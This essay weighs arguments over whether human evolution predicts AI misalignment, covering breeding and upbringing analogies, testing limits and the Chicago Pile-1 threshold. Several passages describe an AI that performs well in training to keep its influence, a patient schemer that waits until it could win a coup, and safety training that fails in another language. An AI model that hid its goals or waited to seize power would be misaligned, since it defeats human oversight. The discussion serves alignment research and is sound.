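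Some people think this alone is cause for alarm. In an exchange with the essayist Kaj Sotala, one commenter pointed out that drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't specify particular actions. People work out how to satisfy them, so their behaviour can change completely when their knowledge changes. For nearly all of history, nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then people learned how diseases spread and, quickly by evolutionary standards, they eradicated smallpox without having developed any new drive. Likewise, an AI that is helpful while people can switch it off might act very differently, from the same motives, once they can't.

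This is a good reason to expect large changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the changes will be bad. The example suggests otherwise, since altruistic people in any century would have been glad to see smallpox disappear. Whether the new behaviour is welcome depends on how closely the underlying drive matched what people originally wanted.

### Whether selection has a target

Sotala himself disputes the first step of the argument. He thinks natural selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

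He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. In a simple version, each of 100 moths carries two copies of a colour gene, and each copy is either light or dark. Thirty-six moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder chooses all of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third.

| Version of the gene | Copies among all the moths | Copies among the chosen moths | Share chosen |
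|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Dark | 80 | 52 | 65% |

The light version is fitter, by a ratio of 90 to 65. But the breeder was aiming at light moths, so it would be odd to say the aim was fitness. The ratio measures how consistently the breeder favored light moths.

The same calculation applies when birds eat the moths that are easiest to see. Factory soot once made dark moths harder to see in some English cities, so they became common, and light moths returned when the air improved. In some bacteria, selection favours a poison together with its antidote, then the antidote alone once every survivor is immune, then neither, and then the poison again. Sotala concludes that there was never one constant goal for human minds to adopt or abandon. Selection did favour caring for one's children, which most people still do.

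The commenter who raised smallpox answered that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder could have picked either colour on a whim. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are better candidates for the target than any colour. Fitness works like the reward in a game with changing opponents. A program that learns Go by playing against other programs may find a tactic that works until its opponents learn to defend against it. The program is still rewarded for winning, even though the best tactic has changed.

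Sotala replied that the Go program is always rewarded for the same recognisable thing, whereas the bacteria face selection for opposite traits at different times. The commenter's answer seems right, because a winning position also looks different against different opponents. Sotala's objection does show how hard it would have been for a brain to represent fitness. A dragonfly's brain is much too small to hold the idea, as another commenter noted, and a bigger brain would do the dragonfly more harm than good. For most of our evolution, humans who reasoned about fitness would probably have made more mistakes than humans with simpler desires.

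This gives developers some hope, since an AI trained on human writing has encountered the idea of human values many times. But lacking the concept can't fully explain why humans don't pursue genetic fitness. People have always been able to count their grandchildren, and someone who wanted only more grandchildren would probably have more of them than someone distracted by comfort, curiosity and status.

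Sotala goes further and suggests that the human record is weak evidence for optimism. Selection gave people many competing desires, but one of them, the desire to look after children, has survived enormous growth in human abilities. Developers could train an AI towards human values alone, so its good behaviour might generalise even better.

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, Dynomight proposes that natural selection's successes in giving people desires are more informative than its failures. If selection failed to give people some desire, the desire may never have been important enough for selection to act on. If it succeeded, as with the human aversion to rotting smells, then selection aimed at that desire alone should have done at least as well. Dynomight also notes that it is hard to decide which desires to count. People who already know how humans turned out can describe almost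 any human behavior as something selection favored.

Developers don't have that advantage. When they select for caring about people, they also select for seeming to care. Sotala's examples show that a drive can last once a learner has it, but not that training will produce the drive its developers intended.

### Family size before modern contraception

Sotala argues that the link between sexual desire and having children was never as simple as in the usual account, where selection gave people a desire for sex, sex led to children, and contraception broke the link. Children need years of care to survive, so a desire for sex alone would have left few descendants. People also need to want children and to look after them, and they have always limited the size of their families in some way. Condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old.

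Sotala cites anthropological evidence that parents among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. He also cites Bugos and McCarthy (1984), who recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births during fieldwork with the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Foragers have small families because they often have to carry young children from place to place, and those children contribute little until their teens. Farmers can put children to work and tend to have large families. Following a suggestion of Robin Hanson's, Sotala thinks growing wealth may be returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, the drives that determine family size still work as they always did. Most people also still have or want children. In a 2022 survey, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

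These facts correct the story about contraception, but they weaken the argument less than they seem to. A forager who raised two children well may have left more surviving descendants than one who tried to raise six, so having a small family could increase fitness. A well-off couple today could raise six but usually doesn't. If people have returned to foragers' habits in conditions where those habits no longer maximise descendants, then old drives are having new effects, as step 4 claims.

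*A lot of people want kids*, from the website that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds everyday evidence. Birth rates are falling. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs, and sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. Few tyrants have used their power to father thousands of children. There are exceptions, including men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes breaking the law, but they are rare enough to attract attention.

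### Molecules and traits

People also disagree about what selection copies. The book's website describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The patient becomes immune to every illness, lives much longer and keeps the same personality. The website predicts that most parents would eventually choose this for their children, and concludes that people want children and families but have no wish to spread DNA.

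*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that selection never favoured spreading DNA for its own sake. "Gene" can mean a stretch of a molecule or a unit of inheritance, and selection acts on the second. If it favoured copies of the molecule, cells would be full of spare copies of the genome, which an animal could make using almost no resources. Cells don't fill up this way because extra copies don't produce extra offspring with the animal's traits. On this view, parents who care about passing on their traits already care about what selection favours, and children without DNA would count fully towards their parents' fitness as long as they inherited those traits and could pass them on.

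The biological point is correct, so the thought experiment needs to specify whether the new machinery passes on each family's particular traits. If it does, the parents lose nothing by the standard of natural selection. If the machinery is the same in everyone, their line of inheritance ends with the treatment, and parents who accept it give up fitness for something else. The website's prediction seems plausible even in that case, since adoptive parents love their children without having a genetic stake in them. The conclusion therefore still holds, but it relies on what people would do with a technology that doesn't exist.

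### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell rejects the premise that evolution failed to align humans with genetic fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he points to the number of people. He calculates that if an ordinary great ape species scores 1 on this measure, humans score more than 10,000, and they reached that score in very little time. He compares this to AI development that turns out better than anyone had hoped.

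He also argues that if intelligence usually led creatures away from reproduction, we should expect to find ruins left by species that became intelligent and then died out, such as the cities of intelligent dinosaurs. Nobody has found any. He allows that an observer selection effect would hide such a failure among our own ancestors, but not among other species. Still, if no other species ever became intelligent enough to build a city, the absence of ruins is no evidence of what such species tend to do.

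The main objection is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the population shrinks as a result. Suppose that some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. A plant with a trunk always leaves 5 per cent more offspring than one without, but as trunks spread, the shade reduces every plant's offspring, by 10 per cent once all the plants have trunks. If each bush originally left one offspring, each tree ends up leaving 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945. Trunks therefore spread until every plant has one, and the population then shrinks by 5.5 per cent a generation.

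Human genes compete mainly with other versions of the same genes in other humans. If every family grew tenfold, no version would gain on any other, so by this standard a population of eight billion doesn't measure success. Cannell answers that selection also acts on whole groups and species, which limits genes that spread in ways that harm everyone else. His critics accept that it does, but think human design comes almost entirely from competition within the species.

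Cannell continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October 2023 dialogue with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. He reasons that for about 10,000 years people have reshaped the world according to what human brains want, and that the result scores extremely well on genetic fitness. Any gap between what people want and fitness must therefore, he argues, have had little effect. He doesn't think childless individuals undermine this argument, because many individuals in most species never reproduce. He estimates that more than half of women have had children, but perhaps less than half of men.

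TekhneMakre thinks one has to ask what a childless person could have done. Many people could obviously have had more children if they had tried, and they know it. TekhneMakre also warns against counting reproductive success that comes from power. People develop technology for their own reasons, it makes them powerful, and for a while powerful people become numerous. Almost any goal would have led them to seek power, so their growth in numbers is weak evidence of which goal they had.

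This reply also applies to AI. A system with the wrong goals might serve its developers extremely well while it was acquiring abilities and resources. Its good results during that period would not show that its goals were right, just as the size of the human population does not show that human goals match genetic fitness. But Cannell is right that an outcome can fall short of the maximum without being a disaster. If AI served human interests as well as people have so far spread their genes, most of its developers would be very pleased.

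His optimism also depends on how AI arrives. He finds the human precedent reassuring if many AI systems develop side by side, because he thinks a large population is nearly always better aligned than its worst members. He compares a single system suddenly taking over the world to one medieval person acquiring magical powers. In the medieval case, he puts the chance that the resulting world would still do well by the standard of genetic fitness at only 50 to 90 per cent, and he regards the equivalent risk for AI as high. He considers such a takeover unlikely, but readers who expect a sudden takeoff will find little reassurance in his argument, even if they accept all of its claims about biology.

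By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had given up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, because natural selection has no plans or preferences that humans could violate. TekhneMakre proposed a narrower term, "selection-misalignment", for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that aims at another. Humans fit this description regardless of the size of their population.

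### What people would do with more power

Cannell wants to judge the human case only by what has happened so far. He thinks that calling human success temporary assumes the disaster that the argument is meant to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares think the record is misleading because people haven't yet had the means to get everything they want. They argue on their website that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they enjoy but led them to reproduce less, people have used it.

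Natural selection might still correct the drift. Suppose some people inherit a strong desire for children and have four for every three that other people have. If the two groups start out equal in size, then after seven generations (about 175 years) the first outnumbers the second by (4/3)⁷, or roughly 7.5 to one, and makes up 88 per cent of the population. Real desires are only partly inherited, so the actual change would be slower. Culture and technology can change much more within a single generation, and if people learned to edit or replace their genomes, selection might never catch up.

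Nobody can tell from the historical record whether humans with far greater powers would do badly by the standard of genetic fitness, because that depends on choices people haven't had to make. TekhneMakre adds that what people say they want is already evidence of what they would choose, and hardly anyone hopes for a world populated by copies of their own genes. So it is reasonable to expect that such humans would do badly by that standard. But this is still a forecast, and the strong conclusion about AI is uncertain too because it depends on it.

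Even if the forecast is right, those humans would probably still have friends, families and children of some kind. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would think they had kept nothing that matters, but someone who had wanted humans to love their children would be satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to be disappointed like the person who cared only about fitness. They predict that an AI with something like kindness would eventually find a substitute that lacks what humans value in kindness, as sucralose lacks the calories of sugar. The human example can't show whether they are right, because that depends on how close the AI's version of kindness is to ours at the start.

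## Whether deliberate training differs from natural selection

The argument from genetic fitness carries over to AI only if training a model is much like natural selection, and many critics think it is not. Nobody supervised human evolution, whereas developers choose what a model learns from, watch how it behaves and retrain it when they dislike the result. These critics mostly accept that a learner can acquire goals nobody intended, but they doubt that human evolution shows how often this will happen when people are trying to prevent it.

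### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher William MacAskill made this criticism in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on X. He objects to using evolution as a guide to how hard alignment will be, mainly because nothing was steering evolution toward creatures that would keep maximising genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be working on the equivalent problem for AI. He accepts using evolution to give newcomers the gist of AI training, or to show that a system may act differently once it leaves its training conditions.

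Contraception shows the difference. Early humans had no reliable contraception, so selection couldn't favour people who would have wanted many children even with access to it. A developer in charge of human evolution could have given contraception to a few thousand people in each generation, seen who stopped having children, and bred from the others.

MacAskill lists further advantages. Developers can observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones they design to make it misbehave. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout its training, while natural selection could only pick among the minds that randomly varied genomes produced. Interpretability tools let developers partly see what happens inside a network. Developers can also train against a general desire to multiply or gain power, which natural selection strongly favors.

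In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) adds that no engineer could pause evolution, try some clever test cases and make changes, and that evolution involved no companies that had to sell a useful product and obey laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

The two processes also act on different things. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), in a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, points out that selection can only change the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. The human genome has about three billion letters, far fewer than the brain has neurons, so genes can't specify the cells one by one, let alone the connections between them. Selection therefore has only coarse control over what an animal wants, whereas gradient descent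 adjusts every parameter of a network.

Feedback comes more often in training, too. Genetic fitness shows up in how many grandchildren a person has, perhaps fifty years later, and that one number reflects everything the person did. A language model gets a correction for every word it predicts. But developers also care about some results that take decades, such as whether an AI will eventually lead humanity into disaster, and they can't train on those.

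These differences are real, and they make it unreasonable to estimate a failure rate for AI from the human case, but they don't show that developers will succeed. Gradient descent can adjust each parameter precisely, but only in the direction that improves the score, and developers don't know which parameters hold a model's goals. If two goals earn the same score, as seeking doors and seeking red things did in the maze described earlier, finer control over the parameters doesn't help training distinguish between them.

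### Breeding as the closer comparison

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin*, Christiano calls natural selection a rather weak analogy for training because people can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding would be a better one. In his view, humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully in every generation, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond any human's.

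A breeder decides which trait to select for and where the animals live, much as developers decide what a model should do and which text and tasks it sees. Breeders can also predict roughly how quickly a trait will change, with the formula

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on, and *R* is the gain in the next generation. If a herd averages 50 points on a test of docility, the chosen parents average 60 and the heritability is 0.3, their offspring will average about 53. Any other trait that depends on the same genes will also change, whether or not the breeder wants it to.

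Domestication fits this picture. People have made dogs much more docile than wolves, but it took a very long time and some dogs still bite. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the faces they wanted but unintentionally gave the dogs breathing problems. If AI training is like this, developers should expect to get most of what they select for, plus some surprises. This forecast is much milder than the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Christiano himself describes the lesson of breeding as tentative.

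A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, answered him with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can hardly tell orange from green. Selection made them hard for deer to see, but it didn't prevent a colour that humans spot easily. Developers likewise improve an AI only on the measures they know how to test, and they don't know what those tests miss. A dog breeder starts with a familiar animal whose traits vary in fairly predictable ways, whereas an AI might pass every test and still differ from what its developers had in mind far more than any dog could.

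One critic thought this reply made the outcome of training sound too arbitrary. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that fit their training data, and most of the strange solutions that would also fit are complicated. Developers can also supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English as well as a language model writes it. The critic still thought alignment was hard, because developers may not know which examples would teach the right behaviour, and the simplest solution may be a bad one.

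This seems to me the better account of the problem.

It explains why training works as often as it does, and it attributes the difficulty to the choice of data, which developers can improve.

Breeding stops being a good guide to AI training once the animals can understand the breeder. A wolf can't work out that calm behaviour will get it chosen, but a human in Christiano's breeding programme could. Christiano accepts that an AI could too. He agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do well in training from almost any motive, because doing well preserves its influence over the world. His hope therefore depends on the trainers improving as fast as the AIs, so that they can still tell friendliness from pretence.

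### Upbringing as the closer comparison

Other critics think AI training is best compared to how one person acquires values. As *IABIED Book Review* reports, they point out that learning changes the brain's connections directly, much as training changes a network's parameters, whereas evolution only sets up the brain's general layout and reward circuits. Pope used the same comparison to argue about the speed of AI progress, while these critics apply it to goals. A child finds some things rewarding from birth, such as food, warmth and approval, and years of experience turn these into values such as honesty or loyalty to friends.

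The outcome looks more hopeful if training is compared to raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain, they control only some of what the child experiences, and they didn't choose what the child finds rewarding. Most children still grow up to get along reasonably well with others. AI developers control the data and the rewards, and can repeat the training if it goes badly.

Another essay discussed in the same review argues that human engineers take evolution's role in AI development. People invented gradient descent and nearly all the other important learning methods. Such methods are often simple enough for a person to devise, and an automated search would take an enormous amount of computation because it might have to train a large model to test each candidate. The learning methods would then come from people who know what they want.

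The reviewer nevertheless sees two levels in a common way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a computer uses their choices to build a reward function, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. A second round of training adjusts the chatbot to score well on that function. The reviewer compares the reward function to what evolution builds into a brain, and the second round to learning within a lifetime. The description is fair, but it supports the upbringing comparison at least as well. A child's reward circuits are effectively fixed at birth, while developers can inspect the reward function's scores and replace the function.

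A more serious objection is that children inherit many traits that make them easy to bring up, including a capacity for sympathy, and a model inherits none of these. Training on human writing teaches it what people value, but a person can know what others value without sharing those values. Many children also avoid punishment by following their parents' rules when someone is watching, then leave home with quite different values. And a child who is praised for sharing may come to care about sharing, praise, or being seen to share. The upbringing comparison is therefore still consistent with the weak conclusion that a learner may pursue something related to what its training rewarded, but it gives much less support to the claim that the result will nearly always be alien.

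### What tests can't reach

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. But he thinks these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all of humanity. He says the book uses the human case to illustrate that the link between what a process selects for and what a much smarter mind eventually wants is complicated by default. In his account, the book never made the broader claim that people will fail because evolution failed.

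He then makes the argument without appealing to evolution. Selecting for success tends to produce a mind with many separate drives whose combined effect happens to be success during training. He says current AI systems show signs of this, including odd behaviour that their developers tried hard to remove. The developers' repairs seem to hide problems without fixing their causes. For example, he mentions safety training that failed as soon as users switched to Portuguese.

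This version has the advantage that people can check its premises on existing systems. It also no longer depends much on evolution. If developers learned to make repairs that held across languages and situations, the third premise would weaken, regardless of what had happened in human evolution.

Bensinger answers the point about testing mainly with a story about a general. A ruler says that the general can never stage a coup, because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but on some day it becomes large enough to win, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day don't reliably show what he will do after it. Even if the ruler can read the general's mind and stops him from wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, that fix also has to keep working after that day, in conditions where nobody could have tested it.

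More testing may not help. If an AI misbehaves in 1 per cent of all situations, the chance that 500 independent tests all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But if it misbehaves only when it could really seize power, and no test gives it a real chance to do so, any number of tests will miss it. Developers could try to fool the AI into believing it could seize power. But as one defender of the evolution analogy said, a person told that they were now emperor of the galaxy would not believe it, so telling them this would reveal little about how they would rule.

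This also partly answers the contraception example above. A developer in charge of human evolution could have tested people with contraception only if the developer had known it was coming. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to invent options that its developers never thought of. They also expect some problems to appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals for a long time or has built other AIs. One defender of the book therefore complained that MacAskill had left out the parts that support its strong conclusion. A critic replied that the book doesn't separate its claims so carefully, and that few readers would interpret it that way.

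Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures. Researchers can already study small-scale versions of the problem, including AI systems that behave well in order to deceive. He also sees no reason why training at low intelligence would have to carry over to high intelligence in one leap, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

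MacAskill similarly imagines a chain in which people first align an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align the next one, and so on. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sharp divide between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. He suspects they are assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

Bensinger says his argument doesn't rely on a sudden jump, and the story of the general supports him, since the army grows gradually. He compares a gradual takeoff with a sudden one to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. But a gradual rise does affect what the ruler can learn. The day before the general could win a coup, he could perhaps have seized a province, and the ruler can see whether he did. Such evidence can come from situations closer and closer to the one where the general could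 win a coup, but never from that situation itself. Its value depends on whether the AI expects better opportunities later, because a patient schemer wouldn't seize the province.

MacAskill has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent, so he doesn't think the problem is solved. But in the comments he asked Bensinger how anyone can be confident that present research will stay insufficient even with extra time and help from AI, if it is only insufficient, as Bensinger says, and not irrelevant. The story of the general doesn't answer this, because it shows how loyalty tests could fail but not how often they would.

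### Experiments on proxies and their repair

In the 2022 CoinRun experiment, an AI learned to run to the end of each level instead of to the coin, a simple example of a trained system learning a proxy. *IABIED Book Review* explains that "go to a yellow thing" and "go to a round thing" would also have earned the same reward. A preference for simple solutions may then determine which goal the AI learns, and the simplest goal may not be what its developers intended.

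If the developers move the coin in one level out of twenty, an AI that always runs to the end loses up to 5 per cent of its reward compared with one that looks for the coin, and gradient descent can act on that difference. If the coin never moves, the difference is zero however long training lasts.

This result partly supports the analogy. It shows that gradient descent can produce the kind of mismatch that natural selection did, so the mismatch isn't peculiar to genomes or brains. But it also shows that developers can notice a wrong goal and change the training environment, which evolution couldn't do. The AI in CoinRun wasn't aware of being trained, however, and the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. The experiment therefore didn't test a system that could pretend to have the intended goal, or a wrong goal that nobody had anticipated.

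In a more recent study of repair in language models, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work as alignment researchers on ten known kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into breaking its rules). The automated researchers proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once, while largely preserving its general abilities.

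The automated researchers' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark they had not worked on, to audits of the model's behavior over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The human methods did worse than the best automated ones, and starting the automated researchers with human ideas didn't improve their results. But the humans had only one attempt, so the comparison may understate what they could do with more.

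This is good evidence for MacAskill's side. Natural selection could not detect a failure, change the training and check the result on something new, and here machines did much of that work. The gains also carried over to other tests, which counts against Bensinger's claim that repairs only cover up problems, at least for these ten. If the training had only taught the model to pass particular benchmarks, its gains should have been much smaller on other tests.

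But the study covers only failures that researchers can already measure. A benchmark for deception works because somebody knows what deception looks like in its test cases, and nobody has a benchmark for what an AI would do if people could no longer stop it. A model 4.7 times larger is a fair test of whether a repair survives some growth in size, but people can still switch off and retrain that model. Reducing a failure is also different from removing it, which matters if a single lapse could be disastrous.

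*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how automated research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it were honest. Important parts of alignment research are "fuzzy", with no clear measure of success, and many of these are hard for people to supervise. An automated programme could therefore produce convincing results with serious errors that neither the people nor the AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next system in the false belief that it was safe.

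This danger arises at every step of MacAskill's chain, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. If there are ten steps, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious error that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because a later generation might catch an earlier mistake, or higher, because a system that has inherited a mistake may be less able to notice it.

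## Nuclear fission and powered flight as precedents

Critics of the arguments from evolution rely heavily on the fact that nobody steered natural selection. Inventions are different, because people built the first reactor and the first aeroplane on purpose. Yudkowsky has used such cases since 2008, at first to argue that one small further step can completely change how a system behaves, and later in arguments about forecasting and safety.

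### How the first reactor crossed its threshold

Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in 1942 in a rackets court under the stands of a university sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the pile's materials as 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape the pile, some are absorbed by other atoms without splitting them, and some split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

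If *k* is below 1, every chain dies out. The average chain contains 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting the first, which is 100 at *k* = 0.99 and about 1,700 at *k* = 0.9994. This formula comes from the same sum that gave the lifetime of a copied skill in Ngo's argument about culture. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

A few uranium atoms are always splitting by themselves and starting new chains, so below the threshold the radiation settles at a steady level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). The team controlled *k* with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December, Fermi had the last rod pulled out in stages, and after each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes, with *k* at 1.0006.

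*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* emphasizes that a small difference in a nuclear pile's neutron multiplication factor can determine whether the chain reaction keeps growing. At 0.9994 the reaction settles down, while at 1.0006, about an eighth of one per cent higher, it grows until something stops it.

Yudkowsky says the doubling went on for 28 minutes, which at two minutes per doubling is a rise of about 16,000-fold. Historical accounts disagree about the time. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* also has the reactor running for 28 minutes before the shutdown at 3:53, but Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* dates the start of the chain reaction to 3:42, which leaves eleven minutes, enough for only a 45-fold rise at the same rate. The first full narrative, Allardice and Trapnell's *The First Pile* (1946), relies heavily on participants' memories, so some disagreement is unsurprising.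 The threshold, which matters to Yudkowsky's argument, was real on either account.

Two minutes is a very long time in nuclear physics. The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are "delayed", meaning that they come from fragments of split atoms that decay seconds later. If we count only the "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, *k* was 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. Prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction, so its growth depended on the delayed ones.

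At *k* = 1.0006, the reaction rate doubles in about 1,160 generations (ln 2 divided by 0.0006). About 0.6% of the neutrons are delayed, by 13 seconds on average, so an average generation lasts roughly 0.006 × 13, or 0.08 seconds. Doubling therefore takes about a minute and a half, close to what the team saw. According to Yudkowsky, a pile that reached 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone would double every tenth of a second. That looks too fast for graphite, where a generation lasts around a thousandth of a second and doubling would take about one second, but either speed would be too fast for anyone to control the rods by hand.

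Fermi's margin for error was therefore about 0.65 per cent in *k*. If he had exceeded it, the pile would have melted or caught fire, but it would not have detonated like an atomic bomb, in which explosives compress the fuel until *k* is around 2.3.

### From neutrons to improvements in AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and he called this an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the process recursive self-improvement, even when people still do almost all the work.

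For AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper sketches what would follow from different values:

- If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. At *k* = 0.9, each discovery eventually leads to ten, counting itself, and then the process needs a new push from outside.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's mental work. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
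- If *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, one AI might improve itself enormously before anyone else could respond.

The difference between prompt and delayed neutrons also has a counterpart in AI. An AI can make some improvements immediately, by rewriting its software or getting access to existing computers. Others have to wait for a new chip factory. Suppose *k* is 1.1, so that activity grows about 117-fold in 50 rounds. That growth takes more than eight years if each round lasts two months, but about seven weeks if each round lasts a day. Someone can therefore believe that AI research will become self-sustaining and still expect a slow takeoff.

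After the last withdrawal of the control rod, the radiation in the pile rose as it had after the earlier ones, and observers had to wait to see that it wasn't levelling off. Because the radiation never jumped, crossing the threshold was not a discontinuity as defined earlier. Fission later produced a huge jump in the power of explosives, but that was a separate event with its own measurements. The pile is good evidence that a tiny change can decide whether a process stalls or runs away, and that the difference may be hard to see at first. It gives no reason to think that an AI's abilities would leap overnight.

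In the pile, *k* hardly changed because the bricks stayed where they were while the neutrons multiplied. In AI research, *k* can change because each improvement alters the system that looks for the next one and also uses up an idea. Suppose *k* starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.02 each round because the easy ideas are used first. Activity then grows for ten rounds, peaks at 2.8 times its starting level and declines. If improvements instead increase the AI's research ability faster than the ideas run out, *k* rises and growth is faster than exponential. The pile gives no evidence about which outcome is more likely, and Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from the growth of hominid brains.

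In 2008 he called the comparison inexact and pointed out that nobody can apply the same software improvement twice. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, he wrote that he intended no argument by analogy and only wanted a simple process to start from.

### What Fermi knew in advance

Readers of the 2008 post objected that Yudkowsky had no precise theory like Fermi's. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. One reader thought Hanson was in Fermi's position, because he was making predictions from established theory while Yudkowsky warned vaguely about surprises. Another replied that Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events, which is nothing like a tested physical model. That seems right, so neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a theory as precise as Fermi's.

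Fermi's team could also predict the threshold before reaching it. Because the radiation below it is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), the reciprocal of the reading falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1. If a counter reads 100, then 125, then 167 as a team adds equal layers, the reciprocals are 0.010, 0.008 and 0.006. The team can then predict that three more layers will bring the reciprocal to zero. Fermi's team was confident enough that Norman Hilberry, who stood by with an axe to cut the rope on an emergency rod, later said he had felt silly. Argonne National Laboratory quotes him as saying that everyone knew the science would be all right.

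Nobody has measured *k* for AI research in this way, although researchers have begun to estimate parts of the feedback. Yudkowsky agrees that present knowledge can't support a forecast like Fermi's. *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 paper, describes the minimum conditions for starting such a takeoff as a "great open uncertainty".

Yudkowsky and Soares now use Fermi's knowledge as a warning. They argue that his pile was safe because he understood it, even though it had no containment building and young men waiting for the draft stacked the bricks. They then imagine the same pile with nobody who understands it. One character says there is no need to stop adding bricks, since scientists can't agree where the danger begins, and the other replies that their disagreement is a reason to stop.

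The second character is right about uranium, because a large enough pile of that design does have a threshold. People dispute whether AI research has a threshold that matters, and whether slow steps such as building factories would hold it back. Ignorance is a good reason for caution when the stakes are this high, but it doesn't make a runaway process more likely.

### Experts who thought success was far off

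In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky uses fission and flight to argue that breakthroughs often look decades away even to the people about to make them, so nobody should wait for a clear sign before working on AI safety. Some of these well-known stories are weaker evidence than they seem.

He writes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in December 1903. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in 1908, in which he joked that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. It is probably true in substance, but Wilbur was already famous when he told it, and he was recalling a discouraged remark rather than a considered forecast.

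He also writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. The colleague replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi then went to work on the experiments. Events that a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi's estimate hardly counts as a blunder. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later put useful fission power fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the citation, and without one the story should not count as evidence.

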